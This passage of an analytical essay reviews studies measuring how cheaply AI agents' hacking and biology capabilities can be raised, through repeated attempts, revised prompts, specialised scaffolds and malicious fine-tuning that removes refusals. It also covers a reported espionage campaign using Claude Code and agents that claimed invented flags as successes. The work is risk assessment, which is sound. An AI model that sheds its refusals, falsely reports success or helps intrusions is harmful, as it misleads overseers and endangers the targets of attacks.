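For task B at three attempts, there are 220 ways to pick three runs and 84 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or 0.62. The average more than doubles between one attempt and ten, although the agent's success rate per attempt hasn't changed. The average can't exceed two thirds, because the agent never solves task C. More attempts raise the score only on tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always.

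The formula doesn't work for revised prompts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. For that method, Wei and colleagues calculated the share of tasks solved within *k* attempts.

### What each method added

The plain agent's average pass@1 on the 36 test tasks was 0.58. The best method raised this by more than 40%, or about 23 percentage points, which removed more than half of the failures. The shares below are calculated from the study's appendix, which lists how many tasks remained unsolved under each method.

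| Setup | Tasks unsolved, of 36 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, one attempt | 15.1 to 16.2 | 55% to 58% |
| One longer attempt (30 rounds) | 15.1 | 58% |
| One attempt after training on 33 successes | 16.8 | 53% |
| One attempt with a revised workflow | 13.2 | 63% |
| Ten attempts | 7.0 | 81% |
| Ten attempts with revised prompts | 6.7 | 81% |

The plain agent's result is a range because the appendix gives two averages from different sets of runs. The averages differ by about one task, so a gap of that size between two methods may be noise.

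Wei and colleagues rank revised prompts first, ahead of plain repetition, but the lead is small. It was largest at five attempts, when revised prompts left 8.0 tasks unsolved and plain repetition left 8.9. At ten attempts the gap was 0.3 of a task. They credit the revisions with helping the agent keep to the output format that the scaffold requires, since formatting failures fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2, but plain repetition cut them to 0.1. A revised attempt also uses more of the budget, because the model has to write the revision. The full budget covers up to 15 rounds of revision or 33 plain attempts.

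Returns from repetition fall quickly. The second attempt solved 3.6 more tasks on average, the third 1.4 and the tenth 0.3. Wei and colleagues describe the pattern with a curve from earlier work on repeated sampling:

$$R(k) \approx e^{a k^{-b}}$$

Here *R* is the share solved after *k* attempts, *a* is negative and *b* is positive. The paper gives *b* as negative, which must be a mistake, since success would then fall with more attempts. Fitting the curve to the counts at one and ten attempts gives *a* ≈ −0.54 and *b* ≈ 0.40. The fitted curve predicts 75% at five attempts, which matches the measured share.

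Wei and colleagues tried attempts of up to 80 rounds, but going past 40 did not help. The agent often got stuck, and in one run with a 60-round limit it sent essentially the same message from the fifth round onward. Very long attempts can also overflow the model's context window, since the scaffold did not shorten old material. Running longer attempts leaves room for fewer of them in the same budget, and 8 GPU-hours are enough for only 5 attempts of 50 rounds each.

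Revising the workflow gave the largest gain for a single attempt. It eliminated the format errors and most of the agent's repetition. The improvement came within the first two revisions, which left 13.2 tasks unsolved, compared with 13.4 after nine. Each revision takes about 2 GPU-hours because the attacker has to test the new workflow on the development tasks, so the budget covers around three.

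Training on the agent's own successes is the least convincing of the five methods. Wei and colleagues write that the model trained for five passes over the data beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But by their own count, the trained model left 16.8 tasks unsolved per run, against 16.2 for the original. After ten passes, the model got stuck repeating itself about twice as often and produced less varied solutions, which makes retrying less useful to an attacker. The whole procedure took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, leaving less than one for further attempts. Perhaps 33 examples are too few, but the experiment gives little support for the idea that self-training on a small budget makes a better hacker.

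### Why hacking suits cheap improvement

Wei and colleagues argue that an agent can improve itself at hacking more easily than at most other work because the result of a hacking attempt can often be checked automatically. For example, an attempt to decrypt a message either produces readable text or doesn't. An attacker doesn't need an expert to identify a successful attempt, so one success in thirty may be enough.

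Success is harder to check in other kinds of work. METR's reward model, for example, could only estimate which of the proposed actions was best. In a hacking exercise, finding the hidden string shows that an attempt worked. This also lets an attacker collect training examples easily, by keeping the successful attempts without reading them.

Ransomware payments alone exceed a billion dollars a year, by an estimate that Wei and colleagues cite, so an attacker may find it worthwhile to spend far more than \$36 on a valuable target. Many other model abilities offer no comparable return to justify repeated failed attempts.

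The gain also depends on whether the attacker can restart from the same position. Someone who has copied a program to a private computer can attack the copy as often as the budget allows, and a failed attempt doesn't affect the next. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. All the results for repeated attempts and revised prompts assume a target of this kind.

### Targets that remember failed attempts

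A live system keeps a record of past activity. It may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block an address that sends suspicious requests, and its owners may start watching it more closely. Wei and colleagues call these targets stateful and assume that the attacker gets only one attempt, so the relevant score is pass@1.

Most of the measured gain disappears if the attacker has only one attempt, because revising prompts and repeating attempts both require more than one. The attacker can still use longer attempts, a better workflow and prior training. The revised workflow raised the share of tasks solved to 63%, a relative gain of 9% or 15% depending on the baseline figure used. An agent on a live system also can't undo a bad step, so extra rounds are worth less there than on a copy.

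Assuming that the attacker gets only one attempt is a simplification, because real defences fall between allowing unlimited fresh attempts and locking the attacker out after the first failure. Suppose that each attempt has a 25% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of locking the attacker out for good. The total chance of success then never exceeds 40%, however much the attacker spends, whereas without lockouts a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

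Attackers can partly get around defences that remember failures. If they learn enough about a target to build a copy, they can practise on the copy before making their one attempt on the real system. Wei and colleagues built this into their design by using the development tasks to represent the copy. An attacker who doesn't care which of many similar organisations to break into also has more than one chance. These defences therefore protect best when the target is unusual and the attacker wants that target in particular.

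### Easy tasks and one modest model

The 40% figure comes from the easiest of the three benchmarks. On the other two, the same agent solved only about 2.6 of Cybench's 40 tasks and 6.5 of NYU CTF's 200 in a single attempt. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased the number of NYU CTF tasks solved from 5.1 to 6.8, a relative gain of 33% but less than one percentage point. With the higher limit, fewer attempts ran out of rounds, but the number that failed because the scaffold could not read the model's output rose from 14 to 61.

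Wei and colleagues report that pass@*k* rose with more attempts on all three benchmarks. The gain depends on how many tasks the model can occasionally solve, and for a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, that includes few of the harder ones. A stronger model would probably gain little from extra attempts on InterCode but more on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) supports this for Cybench, where the share of tasks solved climbed steadily with spending per task. On a set of defensive investigations, the strongest models were close to their best after about 20 tool calls, so extra spending appears to help attackers more than defenders, at least on these two tests.

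The 40% is also less precise than it looks. Each of the 36 test tasks is worth 2.8 percentage points. Wei and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the runs and keeping the tasks fixed, so the intervals show how much the score would change if the agent tried the same tasks again, but not how it would do on different ones. The study also used only one model, so it gives no basis for estimating a compute-equivalent gain.

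The better safety tests already capture part of the gain because they allow repeated attempts. Among the earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues list, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts per task, OpenAI reported pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini, and the British and American AI safety institutes gave o1 ten attempts of up to 100 rounds. None of the listed evaluations let the agent revise its prompts, train on its successes or rewrite its workflow. Going by the failure counts, a tester who allows ten or more attempts misses little by leaving out revised prompts. Reporting only single attempts may miss a great deal, and Wei and colleagues advise raising the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving.

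The result also applies to closed-weight models. More attempts, longer attempts, revised prompts and a new workflow don't change the weights, and the one method that does change them added the least. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that a provider greatly expands what an attacker can do by offering fine-tuning or allowing repeated queries. However, a provider can close an account that makes hundreds of failed break-in attempts.

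### Scaffolds and training built for hacking

All five methods are general and cheap. Other researchers have put much more work into software made specifically for hacking, mostly for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) is the most informative comparison, because it tested AI agents and human professionals on a real network from the same virtual machine. The paper introduces its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent directs up to eight others at once, and compares it with Codex, Claude Code and three research scaffolds.

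ARTEMIS did significantly better than all the other agents. ARTEMIS and Codex both ran on GPT-5, so the gap between them reflects the scaffold. The other agents could not keep working for more than ten hours, lost sight of the overall goal and did only superficial work. ARTEMIS also met none of the refusals that affected Claude Code and MAPTA, although it ran on the same models, and the paper attributes this to its scaffolding and prompts. Its advantage may therefore come partly from avoiding refusals and partly from skill. Both matter to a safety tester, since an attacker benefits either way.

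The choice of model still affected ARTEMIS's results. It ran once with GPT-5 and once with Claude Sonnet 4. Both versions submitted the same number of vulnerabilities, but their results differed significantly, which the paper attributes to the models' knowledge of security.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing with its own experiments, is less favourable to specialised software. General coding agents with ordinary tools and simple prompts were highly competitive. Giving agents more tools did not make them better at breaking in, and looking up outside information sometimes misled them. This agrees with the null results for coding agents. The disagreement with ARTEMIS may be due to task length. A contest task is usually one problem with a definite end, whereas an agent working on a live network for ten hours has to keep notes, set priorities and decide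 what to drop, all of which a scaffold can handle.

According to the review, agents reliably exploited publicly known vulnerabilities only when they had an up-to-date knowledge base about them. Such a knowledge base could keep improving a model after its release, because people keep publishing new vulnerabilities. A model whose training ended last year can gain from this year's additions, which no test on release day could include.

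Fine-tuning on a narrow task gives the highest scores. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists PrivEx-LLM, a system fine-tuned in two stages with rewards that a program could check. It scored 95.8% at gaining higher privileges on Linux machines within 20 rounds. The survey's table of best results has no score for the same model before training, so the size of the gain is unclear. Systems of this kind also each cover only one type of attack. OpenAI saw only a small gain in cyber when it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss, so the 95.8% may reflect the narrowness of the task more than how far training can improve a general hacking agent.

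Attackers have already used a released product in a real campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to Anthropic, as reported in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work against about 30 organisations. That percentage doesn't separate what Claude Code could already do from what was added by any software the attackers built around it.

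### Where multi-stage attacks stall

An intrusion into an organisation's network takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the last, and a contest task usually tests one or two of them. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested agents on such a series in a simulated company network, using two scenarios of nine and ten steps. One model planned and acted, and a second copy of the same model judged from the output whether each step had worked. The agents ran in three modes. In the first, a human expert supplied the list of steps and the criteria for success. In the second, the model drew up its own list. In the third, it started with only an objective and whatever it could observe.

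Five other models then read the full record of each agent's best run and named the main obstacle. In the easier scenario, agents following the expert's list mostly made mistakes in carrying out the steps, such as writing a faulty command. When the agents wrote their own lists, planning became the main problem in all four of the leading models' runs, and the most common mistake was acting on an unchecked assumption. The expert's list seems to have removed a real difficulty, which suggests that a skilled person can add something the self-improvement methods in the Princeton study could not.

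The list did not help agents recover from mistakes in the harder scenario. In every judgment from that scenario, the four leading models did not meaningfully change their approach after failing, whether the list came from the expert or the model. Even with the expert's list, no agent reached the last three of the ten steps. There were exceptions in the easier scenario, where Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a method that wasn't working, tried another and completed the objective. An agent that repeats a failed idea in different words gains little from a longer attempt, as Wei and colleagues also saw with their much weaker model.

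Lohrasbi and colleagues' results weaken the claim that it is easy to check whether hacking has worked. The final success of an attack may be obvious, but the success of earlier steps often isn't. The copy of the model that checked the work sometimes took a program's launch as proof that it was working. The judges found that the checking or the surrounding software contributed to the problems in 72% to 100% of their judgments, depending on the setting. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* similarly reports that agents often invented flags in contests. An invented flag does no harm when the contest software rejects it, but inside a network a false success can mislead the agent at every later step.

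Other AI models made these diagnoses from a few selected runs, without human checking, and Lohrasbi and colleagues don't present them as failure rates. Their network also had no active defender, so it was easier to attack than most real ones. Some of the weaknesses may be general, since *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes that agents in software engineering and web navigation have similar limits in handling tools and keeping a strategy over many steps. If they are, a scaffold or model built to plan better in ordinary office work would also improve hacking agents.

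## Fine-tuning one model for biology and for cyber

The hacking agents in the Canadian tests planned poorly and kept returning to ideas that had failed. OpenAI had found similar weaknesses in August 2025, when it tried to make one of its models as good as possible at hacking, and separately at biology, before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The same team trained the same model with the same general method in both domains, so the results can be compared more directly than most. Biology scores rose much more than cyber scores, but the biggest gain came when the model stopped refusing to answer, and much of the rest came from web browsing.

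The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker can download the weights and retrain them. They therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning, and kept the resulting models private.

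### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The budget is far above the \$36 limit in the Princeton study. At that study's price of just under \$4.50 for an hour on one H100 chip, a million dollars buys about 220,000 hours. OpenAI needed roughly ten times as many, 2.1 million, to train gpt-oss-120b, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The whole run would cost around \$9.5 million, still a seven-figure sum. So the assumption that the attacker could not train a model from scratch seems to rest more on expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts than on the price of the final run.

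OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. It used the same training software as for its own reasoning models. The model had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning before release, so Wallace and colleagues expected gains in particular skills but no dramatic change in general ability.

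They measured the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cyber, so o3 was the main comparison. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed below o3, it was presumably below High too.

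Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune for the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, which is the closest of the three to autonomy. They reasoned that further training would probably reveal little hidden ability, because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and its ordinary training had already covered many software and research tasks. This is plausible, but the study includes no measurement to support it.

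### What changed in biology

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early trials showed that this was where the model trailed human experts most. They reported four main tests:

- *Tacit Knowledge* has multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience.
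- *Gryphon Free Response* asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another AI model grades them against a rubric that OpenAI designed with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous biological agents.
- *ProtocolQA* describes a published laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks how to fix it.
- *TroubleshootingBench* asks similar questions about procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online.

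The scores are percentages. The other open-weight models had no browser and no extra training. OpenAI got around their refusals where it needed to.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, fine-tuned for biology | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, no refusals, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
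| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The most alarming-looking result in the study, the rise from 0 to 71.5 on Gryphon Free Response, is mostly an effect of refusals, since the released model declined nearly all of those questions.

### Willingness and ability

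A test score combines how often a model attempts the questions with how well it does when it tries. Suppose that the model attempts a share *w* of the questions and has an average score of *a* on the ones it attempts, so that its total score is *w* × *a*. The change between an original model (0) and a fine-tuned one (1) then splits into two parts:

$$w_1 a_1 - w_0 a_0 = (w_1 - w_0)\,a_0 + w_1\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

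The first part is restored willingness and the second is added ability. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss that hardly ever refused and found that it kept its general ability. It scored 62.5 on Gryphon Free Response, a fair estimate of *a*₀, the score the released model would have received if it had answered. So 62.5 of the 71.5 points were restored willingness, and about 9 were added ability.

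Wallace and colleagues also tested two versions with browsing, one with the extra biology training and one without, so the rest of the gain can be divided further. Each column below shows the change in points from adding one more step.

| Test | Refusals ended | Browsing | Biology training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| Gryphon Free Response | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +71.5 |
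| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

The total gain averages about 21 points across the four tests, but only about 6 points without the effect of refusals, and browsing supplied two thirds of those 6 points. Averaging such different tests is crude, but the breakdown shows that the total gain would greatly overstate what fine-tuning taught the model.

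The specialist biology training, the expensive part of the procedure, added 0.3 to 4.6 points, and even these small gains may partly be noise. The released model refused many questions only on Gryphon Free Response, so removing refusals should not have affected its ProtocolQA score, but that score fell by 4 points. The 2.6-point gain on ProtocolQA from the biology training that followed is therefore weak evidence that the training helped.

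OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser before release, so many users could probably have gotten much of the gain from browsing without a large training budget. Safety testers can also measure the effect of refusals before release by testing a version that doesn't refuse. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, so a tester who looked only at that model would have concluded that it knew nothing about the subject, even though it already had the ability.

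Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting among copies of the model, which did not improve scores on Tacit Knowledge or on the troubleshooting questions. Voting helps when a model usually gets a question right, as in the mathematics results that Davidson and colleagues collected. It can't supply a fact that most copies lack, which may be why it failed here.

### Against experts and other models

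The fine-tuned model came closer to human experts on some tests than on others. On Gryphon Free Response, even the untrained version scored three times the rough expert estimate of 20% once it stopped refusing. Fine-tuning and browsing closed about 64% of the gap between the released model and the experts on Tacit Knowledge, 20% on TroubleshootingBench and 6% on ProtocolQA. This large effort achieved the least on the last two tests, which are the closest to fixing a failed experiment.

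The expert baselines were calculated in different ways. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the answers that experts chose most often. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which every model in the comparison beat. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with doctorates. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th percentile, but OpenAI's model card describes it as a consensus score and lists the median expert's score as 42%. The fine-tuned model scored 28.2%, well below both figures.

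The fine-tuned model scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA, 6.5 points below it on TroubleshootingBench, and about the same on the other two tests. Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but their chart shows it 1.2 points below. This discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

They also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. Other open-weight models had similar or better scores on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response. On TroubleshootingBench, both versions of gpt-oss were significantly better than the three other models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological risk without substantially advancing the frontier for open models.

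The rivals would probably have done better with a browser and the same training, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's lead. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and included a product apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat that product by about 3 to 5 points and roughly matched o3. In wider testing for the OpenAI model card, which included manual probing, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

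OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the work was under way, which helped its case. A release that clearly advances the frontier in June may add almost nothing in August. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each release is judged only against existing models, a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level. They recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

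### What changed in cyber

OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag tasks in a simulated computer with a command line and standard security tools. The model could also browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that held solutions. Wallace and colleagues kept the hardest group, tasks from professional competitions, for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to chain several steps to reach a goal. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty.

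On the professional tasks, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It finished 3 points below o3, according to the OpenAI model card. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when they gave the agents hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints.

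There was no human baseline. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all the ranges and most of the contest tasks.

The other methods tested raised the score by at most 4 points. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, an internal forerunner of o3, brought no improvement. Having the model propose several actions at each step and pick the best, much as METR's reward model did for GPT-4, gave a minor gain.

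Removing refusals and adding browsing produced most of the biology gain, but neither helped much with cyber. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned agent did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the attempts. Most of what an agent needs in a hacking contest is on the target machine, whereas the answer to an obscure biology question may be in a paper.

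### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker could also just try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need for a 75% score on the professional tasks, using this formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* accounts for how attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones.

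The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. The value of *α* can strongly affect this number. For example, with the invented values *p* = 0.07 and *α* = 0.5, the formula gives 75% at about 367 attempts, while independent attempts with the same *p* would reach it after about 19. Other pairs of values would also produce 367.

The exact figure deserves little weight. The model card describes 16 attempts at each task, so a curve based on those runs would have to extend more than twenty times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that the model will eventually solve every task, but it may never solve some of them. One caption also gives 50%, not 75%, as the target that needs hundreds of attempts.

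Wallace and colleagues note that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts on a private machine, but probably not on a live system.

### Why more hacking practice added so little

Wallace and colleagues blame the model's general weaknesses as an agent. Most of the mistakes in the failed attempts they examined had little to do with security. The agent waited on slow commands, misjudged time limits, made errors in calling its tools, ignored hints, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent without fixing these problems, so training on 264 more tasks was unlikely to fix them.

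METR's results for GPT-4 fit this explanation, since OpenAI's post-training had improved performance far more than METR's later changes did. In both cases, the developer had already achieved most of the gain before anyone else started.

If working for long periods without help was the bottleneck for gpt-oss, general progress on it should raise hacking scores without any special hacking data. What OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 is consistent with that. It said that the cyber ability of its recent models had risen significantly, particularly as they became able to work longer on their own, and that upcoming models were likely to reach High (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

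Still, the study doesn't rule out simpler explanations. The training set was small, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The tests may also have been too hard to show progress, since an agent that goes from failing at the second step of a cyber range to failing at the fourth still scores 0%.

### Larger gains on less trained models

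Differences in scoring explain most of the gap between the small cyber gains for gpt-oss and the large ones in the Princeton study. The Princeton gain came largely from repeated attempts. OpenAI's main cyber score already allows 12 attempts, so its baseline includes that gain.

The tasks differ too. The Princeton gain was on tasks from a high-school contest, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on high-school tasks because they have become too easy to be useful for assessing risk. On professional tasks, an attacker needs the model to do things it can rarely or never do.

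The starting model is the remaining part of OpenAI's explanation, and the one that other groups can check. If prior agent training limits later gains, fine-tuning should help more when a model has had less agent training.

Several groups have fine-tuned open-weight models for hacking since mid-2025. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters improved after training on two stronger models' 486 successful attempts at contest tasks. OpenAI took essentially the same approach with gpt-oss, training it on a stronger model's successes, but saw no gain. gpt-oss may have had less left to learn from such examples, but the two teams also used different models, data and tests.

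A cleaner check would apply one training method to models with different amounts of agent training. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) comes close, with two general model families and a third that its developers had already fine-tuned for software work. But the families differ in too many other ways for a gap in their gains to settle the question.

The largest reported gains come from a more recent paper. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning three open-weight models produced average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark built on known vulnerabilities in real software, and 10.49% across several sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The team has seven people and no large laboratory behind it. If the 10.49% is a relative increase, a model that started at 40% would gain about 4 points, close to OpenAI's largest gain. If it means percentage points, the gain is well above OpenAI's.

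The work is a preprint from a little-known team, and all its scores come from the team itself. Even so, it is a reason not to treat OpenAI's result as the limit of what fine-tuning can do in cyber. OpenAI's training set of 264 tasks was small, and a group that builds much more varied practice material may find gains that OpenAI missed. If so, the August 2025 result was partly due to a lack of training data.

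Outsiders will find the biology half of the study harder to repeat. For example, OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published the Tacit Knowledge questions, and the grading of written answers depends on their rubric.

### A developer judging its own release

Wallace and colleagues call their subject worst-case risk, but they list several reasons they may have underestimated it. Their scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or a command line. Other researchers had already shown that a supervising agent that keeps notes and delegates work can do better, and ARTEMIS later showed the same on a real network. An outside reviewer recommended best-of-several scaffolding for all the tests, but OpenAI declined because it had tried this in part and expected little from full reruns. OpenAI's model card nevertheless warns that better scaffolds could substantially raise the cyber scores.

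The noise could also easily have hidden a real gain of 3 or 4 points, because some of the margins of error are several points wide, especially in cyber. Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a score is only indirect evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model. It brought in three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. For example, it added training data for finding mistakes in procedures and built a new test on unpublished procedures.

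METR (2025) conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval before publication. OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR states that its conclusions did not change. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

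METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High, or its reasons for choosing them. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. At the time, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought ProtocolQA was especially important to whether a model would count as High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored far below experts on that test, but outsiders can't tell how much higher it would have had to score to reach the threshold.

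The definition of the attacker leaves out another way the model could become dangerous. A biology company might heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own legitimate work and then publish the new weights. An attacker could start from that model, and the company would already have paid most of the training cost. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

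## Web tools and laboratory help in biology

Once gpt-oss stopped refusing questions, most of its further gain in biology came from web browsing. That gain was on written tests, but making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work. In July 2025, OpenAI decided that a product with more tools needed stronger biological safeguards. That summer, researchers gave 153 novices a laboratory and let half of them use AI, which tests more directly whether higher scores mean more danger.

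### The same model with and without a browser

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) has the cleanest measurement of what a browser adds. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI tested the released model with and without browsing. The scores below are percentages. In the hacking tests, the model had 12 attempts at each task.

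| Test | No browsing | Browsing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68 | 72 | +4 |
| ProtocolQA | 27 | 28 | +1 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 87 | 90 | +3 |
| Hacking contests, high-school level | 82 | 92 | +10 |
| Hacking contests, university level | 55 | 91 | +36 |
| Hacking contests, professional level | 47 | 70 | +23 |

The biology gains from browsing are small but easier to believe than the apparently much larger gains in hacking, especially on Tacit Knowledge, whose questions have never been published. OpenAI found many hacking attempts in which the model had looked up a published solution, sometimes including the hidden string. Excluding attempts that used such hints lowered the single-attempt success rate on the professional tasks from 29.6% to 17.7%. The scores with and without browsing were then within the margin of error of each other.

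The benefit also depends on the model. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, browsing added 7 points to o3's Tacit Knowledge score and nothing to the smaller o4-mini's. OpenAI judged both models below its High level in biology, though it described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats.

### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with a browser that the model could see and click in, a command line and access to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose the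 High level as a precaution.

Few of the test results moved much. SecureBio, which later tested gpt-oss, ran the last two comparisons in this table.

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | Both above 20% in every category |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA | Highest of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
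| 15 virology questions that o3 usually fails | Failed them as well |
| 10 questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

In April, o3 with browsing and without refusals scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to keep leaked answers out of the test, and o3's score dropped below the expert's. A month later, in the comparison with gpt-oss, o3 scored 39.2%. Leaked answers can apparently change a score by about as much as browsing does.

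The clearest improvement was on the literature questions. SecureBio had picked ten that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured any new model, particularly one trained to search. Chance also matters with so few questions, since a model with a 15% chance on each would get four or more right about one time in twenty. Still, one would expect the improvement to be on these questions, and SecureBio's staff found ChatGPT agent about as good as o3 on tasks that did not need many sources and better on tasks that did.

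It is hard to tell how much of this came from the tools. OpenAI gave o3 a browser in its own tests of written answers and ProtocolQA, so the browser alone can't explain the agent's lead on ProtocolQA. ChatGPT agent was also a new model in the o3 family, and it built on deep research, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to search, read and combine sources. Separating the effect of the tools from the effect of training would require running o3 inside the agent's software, and OpenAI reported no such test. If much of the lead came from training, a customer who gave o3 a better scaffold would have recovered only part of it.

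Partway through SecureBio's testing, the product apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on the two sets of questions SecureBio was testing at the time. This unplanned comparison suggests that working through many steps had helped, though the change also cut the time spent reasoning, and each set had only ten questions.

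OpenAI chose High because several small gains had added up in models that were already close to the threshold. It also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology the next month, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, and did the same with GPT-5.6, released in August 2026.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomised trial whether AI models help people at the laboratory bench. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial with participants who had little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

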